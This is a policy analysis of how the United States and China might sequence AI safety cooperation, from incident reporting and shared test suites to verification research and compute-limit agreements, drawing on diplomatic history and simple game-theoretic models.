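Before CAISSI could share the private tasks, someone would have to decide that doing so serves American interests, and no public rule specifies who. The government would also have to declassify any tasks that came from the classified programme. A company that helped write some of the tasks might object.

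An export lawyer would then look at what the tasks contain. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has controlled certain tools for building and delivering software that breaks into computers. An exception for legitimate security work mostly excludes government bodies in China, and a state-backed laboratory might count as one. A suite of tasks with only puzzles about repaired software flaws would be easier to clear than one that includes working attack tools.

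Even with a licence, CAISSI would risk Shanghai AI Laboratory training its own models on the private tasks. A written promise not to do this would help, but CAISSI could not easily check whether the laboratory had kept it.

On the Chinese side, the legal obstacle is to sending results back. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, Chinese rules from 2021 would forbid the laboratory to tell CAISI and let it tell only the company that makes the software. The exchange would then lose shared warnings about flaws, which are among the most useful things it could produce.

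Each required permission gives someone another chance to block an exchange. Hypothetically, if an exchange needed seven independent approvals and each had a 90% chance of being granted, the chance of getting all seven would be about 48% (0.9⁷). Officials could raise that chance by agreeing in advance on a category of material that both sides may exchange without a fresh review.

They could also begin with the public half of the suite. The laboratory would run it on an open-weight model and check that its scores matched CAISSI's. This would need hardly any permission, and it would show how long each government takes to approve something harmless.

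### When governments have stopped talking

Even when the law permits talks, a government can cancel them over a political dispute. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change and illegal drugs. The climate talks resumed that November, but annual defence policy talks did not resume until January 2024.

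In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023.

In both cases, China's leaders stopped the talks as a way to punish Washington over Taiwan. They had not changed their minds about climate change or become less worried about nuclear accidents. A shared danger therefore doesn't protect a dialogue. It may even make the dialogue a better target, since cancelling talks is a punishment only if the other side wants them.

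The United States has also interrupted contact with China over security disputes. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had entered US airspace. Contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories had ended in 1999, amid the spying scandal that produced the Cox Report.

Suspending talks does not always prevent leaders from reaching an agreement. Biden and Xi made their Lima pledge on nuclear launch decisions four months after China suspended the arms control talks. Technical work is easier to disrupt because engineers have to meet repeatedly, and a single conversation between presidents cannot replace a year of testing.

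### Distillation, chips and Congress

The dispute closest to AI safety work is over *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that China called the charge "groundless".

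The dispute over distillation would complicate joint testing even if relations were otherwise good. A tester who puts thousands of difficult questions to an American model and keeps the answers has collected the material needed to distill it. American companies would therefore have reason to limit the number of questions or to release only the scores, not the full answers. Chinese testers would then have to take more of the results on trust. The companies that Washington accuses of distillation also make some of the models it most wants China to test.

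The chip dispute is larger. The American licensing rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures and that the US Treasury, Bessent's department, helped to draft the latest curbs. The Treasury is therefore offering China cooperation on AI while helping to restrict the chips China needs to build it.

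American politics could change the terms again. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. An analyst cited in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) said Trump now has more reason to want farm sales to China, because they would help him in agricultural states. That favours calm relations. But in early December the outgoing Congress was already considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The new Congress could extend the Wolf Amendment to AI testing, or it could give CAISSI a proper budget and a mandate that permits limited exchanges with China.

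### Ways of protecting the talks

The usual advice is to keep the agenda narrow. This makes legal review easier and prevents some quarrels, since delegates who discuss only incident reports have no reason to argue about censorship. It does not protect the talks from a crisis elsewhere, as the arms control talks of 2024 showed, and a very narrow dialogue may be easy to abandon because neither side would lose much.

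Keeping chips off the agenda is sensible for similar reasons. Stanciuc reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the New York talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The exclusion stops either side from demanding chips in exchange for a safety measure, but it doesn't stop either government from announcing new controls outside the talks. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new restrictions just before a round, which would address this problem more directly. Washington did the opposite in November and the leaders met anyway, so such a pause may not be essential for a summit. It could still matter for talks between lower officials, who have less freedom to ignore an insult.

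Stable technical staff would probably help more than either measure. The American and Russian laboratories worked well together partly because the same scientists dealt with one another for years, and CAISSI offers no such continuity now. Some of the work could go to a federally funded research centre, an independent organisation that works mainly for the government. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using several such centres, including MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the classified tests. Its reasons are domestic, but these centres could also keep the same experts on a dialogue when political appointees changed. Los Alamos, which led much of the work with Russia and China, is a federally funded centre.

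Fixed dates would make it harder to suspend talks quietly, because other people would notice a missed meeting. The 2026 AI dialogue was scheduled for November without a specific date, and no public session seems to have followed. The new Board of Trade did hold its first meeting, by video on 13 November, according to Ng. Video is poor for building trust among engineers and unsuitable for discussing secrets, but officials could use it to keep to a schedule when a visit would be politically awkward.

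### Does the trade channel protect AI talks or expose them?

One argument for keeping AI in the trade talks is that these talks have continued through other disputes, because both governments need the trade relationship too much to give it up easily. When China retaliated against the United States in August 2022, it did not suspend economic talks, and the US Treasury Secretary met her Chinese counterpart five months later. In 2026, Bessent and He met in New York 12 days after the Americans made the distillation accusations.

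The Treasury may also be more willing than other agencies to keep talking. A contributor to DigiChina argues that the Treasury puts national security first but is slower than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of dealing with China. Beijing has its own reason to protect a channel to Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by China Money Network, says Chinese officials blame the latest chip curbs on divisions inside the administration, which makes the president worth cultivating.

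The trade channel also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. If either issue led to a dispute, He and Bessent would have little time for AI, and each might withhold cooperation on safety to gain something on minerals or tariffs. Trade negotiators are trained to ask for something in return. That habit is harmful in an incident channel, where a government should send a warning regardless of what the other side has done on trade.

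The channel seems well suited to authorising AI work between Washington and Beijing, but not to carrying it out. Bessent and He can get a quick decision from their presidents, name the offices responsible and approve a category of material for exchange. Engineers and duty officers could then do the work under separate written terms. Those terms should state that, if the trade truce ends, the incident line stays open and its staff keep answering test messages.

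## In what order should the steps come?

Any dispute could interrupt talks between the United States and China, so the two countries have good reason to begin with work they could lose without much harm. Several specialists recommend this. Others think AI is advancing too fast for small steps and want binding limits within a few years.

### The argument for starting small

Game theorists have a simple way of working out when rivals who deal with each other repeatedly will keep a bargain. In every round in which both sides cooperate, each gains a value *v*. A side that cheats makes an extra one-time gain *t*, but the other side then refuses to cooperate ever again. A gain in the next round is worth only a fraction *d* of the same gain now, a gain in the round after that *d*², and so on. Cheating therefore costs

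*dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d)*

and cooperation holds only if

*t ≤ dv / (1 − d)*

If *v* is 1, a side that gives the next round a weight *d* of 0.8 will turn down a gain from cheating of up to 4, while a side with a *d* of 0.5 will turn down a gain of at most 1. The weight depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If American officials see a one-in-five chance that a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs will end the talks before the next round, their *d* cannot be above 0.8, however patient they are.

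Modest early steps pass this test because a government gains little by cheating on them. Breaking a promise to exchange testing methods saves some staff time, whereas secretly continuing a training run it had promised to stop might give a government a lasting lead. A value of *d* that easily supports the exchange may therefore be far too low to support the limit on training.

Governments can also make a difficult exchange easier by dividing it up. For example, a yearly exchange worth 1 to each side, with a weight of 0.5 on the following year, fails if the gain from cheating is 2, because the limit on that gain is 1. If the two sides exchange a quarter as much every three months, the gain from cheating in any one round falls to 0.5. The weight on the next quarter is about 0.84, which raises the limit to about 1.3, so the exchange holds. This works for test results, which the two sides can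 send in batches, but not for a secret that is revealed all at once.

The formula assumes that the other side always notices cheating. If it notices only half the time, the limits halve, from 4 to 2 and from 1 to 0.5. Promises that are hard to check should therefore wait until the two sides have found ways to check them. The formula also shows that a step can be too small. If an exchange is worth almost nothing, neither side will mind losing it, so it gives them no reason to keep their promises.

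### When one side expects the race to end

Suppose both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so both will cheat. In the round before, they then have no future cooperation to protect, so they will cheat there too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

Nobody knows when or whether the AI race will end, but believing that the end is near has a similar effect. If Chinese officials think there is an even chance in each round that one country will gain a decisive lead, their *d* is at most 0.5. The gain from cheating also grows as a decisive lead gets closer. The condition has to hold for each side separately, so one government with a short horizon is enough to break the bargain, and the other may refuse to cooperate because it expects this.

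*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the core reason for racing is the fear that a rival will gain such a lead. It argues that cooperation need not be naive about a rival's intentions, because verification can also reduce the danger of the rival getting decisively ahead. In the formula, verification helps by catching cheats more often and before they have gained much.

Expecting the race to end soon does much less to undermine steps where cheating would gain a government little. For example, a government that expects the race to be over in three years could still want to know immediately if a rival's AI agent had entered its power grid by accident.

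### Proposals that start with an exchange of information

MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts from both countries to meet regularly and share what they know about assessing and reducing risks, without making one side's safety measures conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after a gradual process had restored a minimum of trust. Their model for any shared position is the Lima pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the pledge, but each already intended to keep humans in control for its own reasons.

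Cheating is largely not a problem in an exchange like this, because there is no bargain to break. But the exchange probably won't include anything a government would lose much by offering. A government will share a method freely if it gains from the rival's safety and loses little, but it will want something in return for giving the rival early access to a model or letting it visit a data centre.

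Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing", according to China Daily. The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including some that are already public, before trying to negotiate what each must disclose. They would then add to these exchanges gradually. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and spoke at the same event as Chan, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because the two sides lack the data to negotiate it. The exchanges Chan proposes might supply some of that data.

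In ChinaTalk, Kimmel proposes a working group on one or two subjects that would begin with easy information sharing and "ratchet up" to real technical and political cooperation. Kimmel favours starting with the most tractable subjects because he expects the choice for the first dialogue to have an outsized effect. He also warns that both governments may want to talk without acting, either to look responsible or to delay binding rules. A plan that starts small therefore needs a way to tell whether the talks are leading to more cooperation.

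Some supporters of early talks want more ambitious ones. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, thinks the dialogue could soon define red lines for AI-assisted hacking, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. McGuire, by contrast, wants the United States to widen its lead before negotiating limits on both countries.

### Proposals for a binding deal

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for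 those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would forbid training another model on that scale.

Under the draft, nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without larger training runs.

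Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, though they concede that the political will did not exist. A few months earlier, Harack and colleagues estimated that states would need about five years of serious work to be able to verify what data centres compute. The two views are closer than they look, because Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which needs less new technology but demands far more of the host. They also include a staged route to the final agreement, and the steps they recommend taking immediately include hotlines and common standards for testing models for biological and other weapons risks.

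*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes a slower deal called Plan A. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place at audited sites. Kimmel calls the plan "wide-eyed" and thinks Beijing may see such proposals as a covert attempt to contain it.

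Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the plan's advocates, has since suggested a different order. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is wrong, the United States would give up part of its lead without slowing China. But some domestic rules would be useful even if China never matched them, such as a duty on companies to report incidents, which the channel with Beijing depends on.

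### A possible sequence

The table is a synthesis of these proposals and the evidence on each form of cooperation. No government has adopted it.

| Stage and activity | What it exposes | Institutions and trust it needs | Sign that it works | How to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and published methods: agree on definitions and comment on each other's public guides | Very little that is not already public | One contact office on each side; hardly any trust | Both governments publish the same definition of an AI incident | Stop attending |
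| Incident reporting: send warnings and answer test messages | Failures, and sometimes software flaws | Duty officers, and companies that report to them; confidence that the rival will not exploit an admission | Prompt replies, and a report of an incident the other side had not noticed | Give short notice, but keep the line open for emergencies |
| Comparable tests: run agreed tests and exchange scores | What models can do and how testers work | Testing bodies with stable staff and permission to share; some confidence in the other side's scores | Matching scores on the same open-weight model | Stop sending results; neither side can take back methods it has shared |
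| Joint research on verification: build checking methods and try to defeat them | Skill in hardware design and attack | A laboratory with equipment that neither side considers secret; working trust between engineers | One team breaks a method and the other repairs it | Take the published designs home and discard the shared devices |
| Mutual checks: apply the methods to real data centres | Records, sites and weak points in security | A written agreement, legal powers over companies and a procedure for disputes; equipment that both sides trust | The two sides investigate a suspicious result and settle it | Give long notice and allow a final inspection |

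The sign that a stage has succeeded is something a government could not easily produce by holding another meeting. An incident channel that has only carried greetings has passed a technical test. It passes a harder one if American officials use it to report an embarrassing accident that Beijing had not detected.

The right notice period for withdrawal differs from stage to stage. A government will join an exchange of methods more readily if it can leave the next day. Quick withdrawal from mutual checks would be dangerous, because a state could stop inspections just before it began work it wanted to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft agreement requires 12 months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.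 A government would need to be very sure of an agreement before it accepted such terms.

The order is debatable for one step, verification research. Bucknall and colleagues consider it less risky than evaluations, so on risk alone it would come before comparable tests. It comes later here because it needs a joint laboratory and its results are of little use until the governments have claims they want to check.

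### Does trust at one stage carry over to the next?

The history is mixed. American and Russian weapons scientists moved from experiments in basic physics to guarding plutonium, with many of the same people involved throughout. American and Chinese weapons scientists also got to know and trust each other over many years, but Congress did not share that trust, and their joint programme ended amid the spying scandal of 1999.

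Good behaviour when there is nothing to gain by cheating is also weak evidence of how a rival will behave later. Suppose an official thinks the other government is equally likely to be reliable or to be waiting for a good opportunity to cheat. If a reliable government always answered test messages and an opportunist did so 95% of the time, an answer would raise the official's confidence that the government is reliable only from 50% to 51%. If a reliable government always admitted to an embarrassing incident and an opportunist did so 40% of the time, an admission would raise that confidence from 50% to 71%.

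A government therefore learns most about the next stage from one that includes a small version of the same temptation. For instance, before comparing scores on secret models, the two sides could exchange scores on models that both can examine, including some disappointing scores for their own companies' models. Each could then check whether the other had reported them honestly.

Practical knowledge, such as who answers messages and how long approval takes, may carry over most reliably from one step to the next, but even this does not pass automatically from unofficial talks to official ones. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019, and the project has produced three reports on terminology. Yet when the US and Chinese governments announced their dialogue in September 2026, they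 still used different names for the technology. Officials could save time by starting from those reports.

### Can the stages run in parallel?

Some stages depend on others. Two testing bodies cannot compare scores until they agree on what a test measures, and inspectors cannot use a verification device until engineers have built it. But the two governments could begin verification research and an incident channel in the same month, because the research does not need a working channel and the two employ different people. Hardware engineers would build and attack the devices, while duty officers would staff the channel.

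They would then have to decide whether to link the stages. If cheating on one ended cooperation on all of them, each side would have more to lose by cheating. With *d* at 0.8, linking two stages that are each worth 1 raises the greatest temptation that cooperation can withstand from 4 to 8, provided a side can cheat on only one at a time. But linking the stages also means that one dispute can end them all. China halted eight areas of cooperation at once after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, though none of them had caused the dispute.

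It seems better to run several stages in parallel and keep them separate, especially incident reporting, which is most valuable when relations are worst. But staffing limits how many stages the governments can attempt at once. The American testing centre already has too few people for its domestic work, and the same small group of experts would probably have to advise on definitions, tests and verification.

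### Is gradual progress too slow?

If each stage in the table took two years and had to finish before the next began, a programme that started in January 2027 would reach mutual checks in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. In an example the group gives, AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. These are one group's judgements and could be far off, but on that timetable the most dangerous period would be over before even one two-year stage had finished.

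Scher and colleagues add that delay could make an agreement harder to verify, because chips may spread to more places, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how an agreement can weaken over time. In the paper's model, two countries pause work on stronger AI but keep adding computers. If the country that is behind later breaks the pause in secret, it has more computers than it had at the start, so it catches up faster. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI models has not changed.

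| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | No |

In the example, the agreement fails in month 19 because by then the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until almost month 32. If it cost twice as much, neither country would enter the agreement. If both sides carry out and verify safety research during the pause, the agreement lasts until about month 25, because the research makes cooperation more valuable.

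The dates should not be taken literally, because the paper's author, the economist Li Gan, chose the costs and benefits for illustration. The model also assumes that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader. This figure follows from targets set by the AI Futures Project, so it does not independently support Kokotajlo's claim that China depends on American progress. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible. A deal that would work now might therefore not work if China closes the gap in computing power.

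Cheaper monitoring would let an agreement hold for longer, and the methods may take years to develop. This is a strong reason to start verification research early. Waiting for incident reporting to succeed first would waste time without making the research much safer. Mutual checks would still have to wait until the methods exist and there is an agreement to use them.

Slow progress also matters less in the early stages, because they are useful in themselves. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding next year even if the two governments never agreed on anything else.

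### Could a crisis or the leaders skip stages?

A crisis can speed up simple steps. The Washington-Moscow hotline, which needed only ordinary equipment and little trust, opened about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario with a much larger jump. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries go straight to an agreement under which China checks that American development has slowed. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, because it has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

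A crisis could create the political will for such an agreement, but if engineers had not already prepared the equipment to verify it, the two governments would have to rely on chip counts, spies and inspectors stationed at the sites. They would also be negotiating the most intrusive stage when each had the most reason to suspect the other.

Leaders can skip stages even without a crisis. Trump himself directed the AI dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A president can also agree to a limit before anyone has worked out how to check compliance. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the American and Chinese governments promised not to use hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging intent and neither side trusted the other to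 do so.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a more encouraging example of the same order. The two sides agreed on its limit 14 years before their joint experiment on how to verify it, and the US Senate approved the treaty two years after the experiment. The early limit gave scientists a definite claim to check, but it also led to years of accusations that neither side could settle. Leaders who want to announce a limit on AI early could reduce the risk of such disputes by ordering joint work on verification at the same time.

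### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

China and the United States are in the first row of the table and have promised to move to the second. They have a forum for discussing shared terms, but have not published a common definition of an AI incident. As small steps, Chinese testers could send comments on the American draft guide to uplift studies, and American officials could answer them.

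The governments have announced a channel for reporting incidents but have not named the offices that will run it. China Daily reports that, before the November round, Sheehan and Chan hoped it would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and that Chan considered both feasible. By early December, neither government had publicly shown that it had achieved either. The clearest sign of progress would be for both governments to name their offices and confirm that they had exchanged a test message.

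Activity in the later rows is unofficial or one-sided. American and Chinese institutions test each other's models without coordinating, and neither government has announced joint research on verification or any mutual checks.

The leaders' pledges on military AI do not fit any row of the table, because they are promises about conduct with no agreed way to check them. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen agreement, according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Agreeing on what "military decisions" means would belong in the first row.
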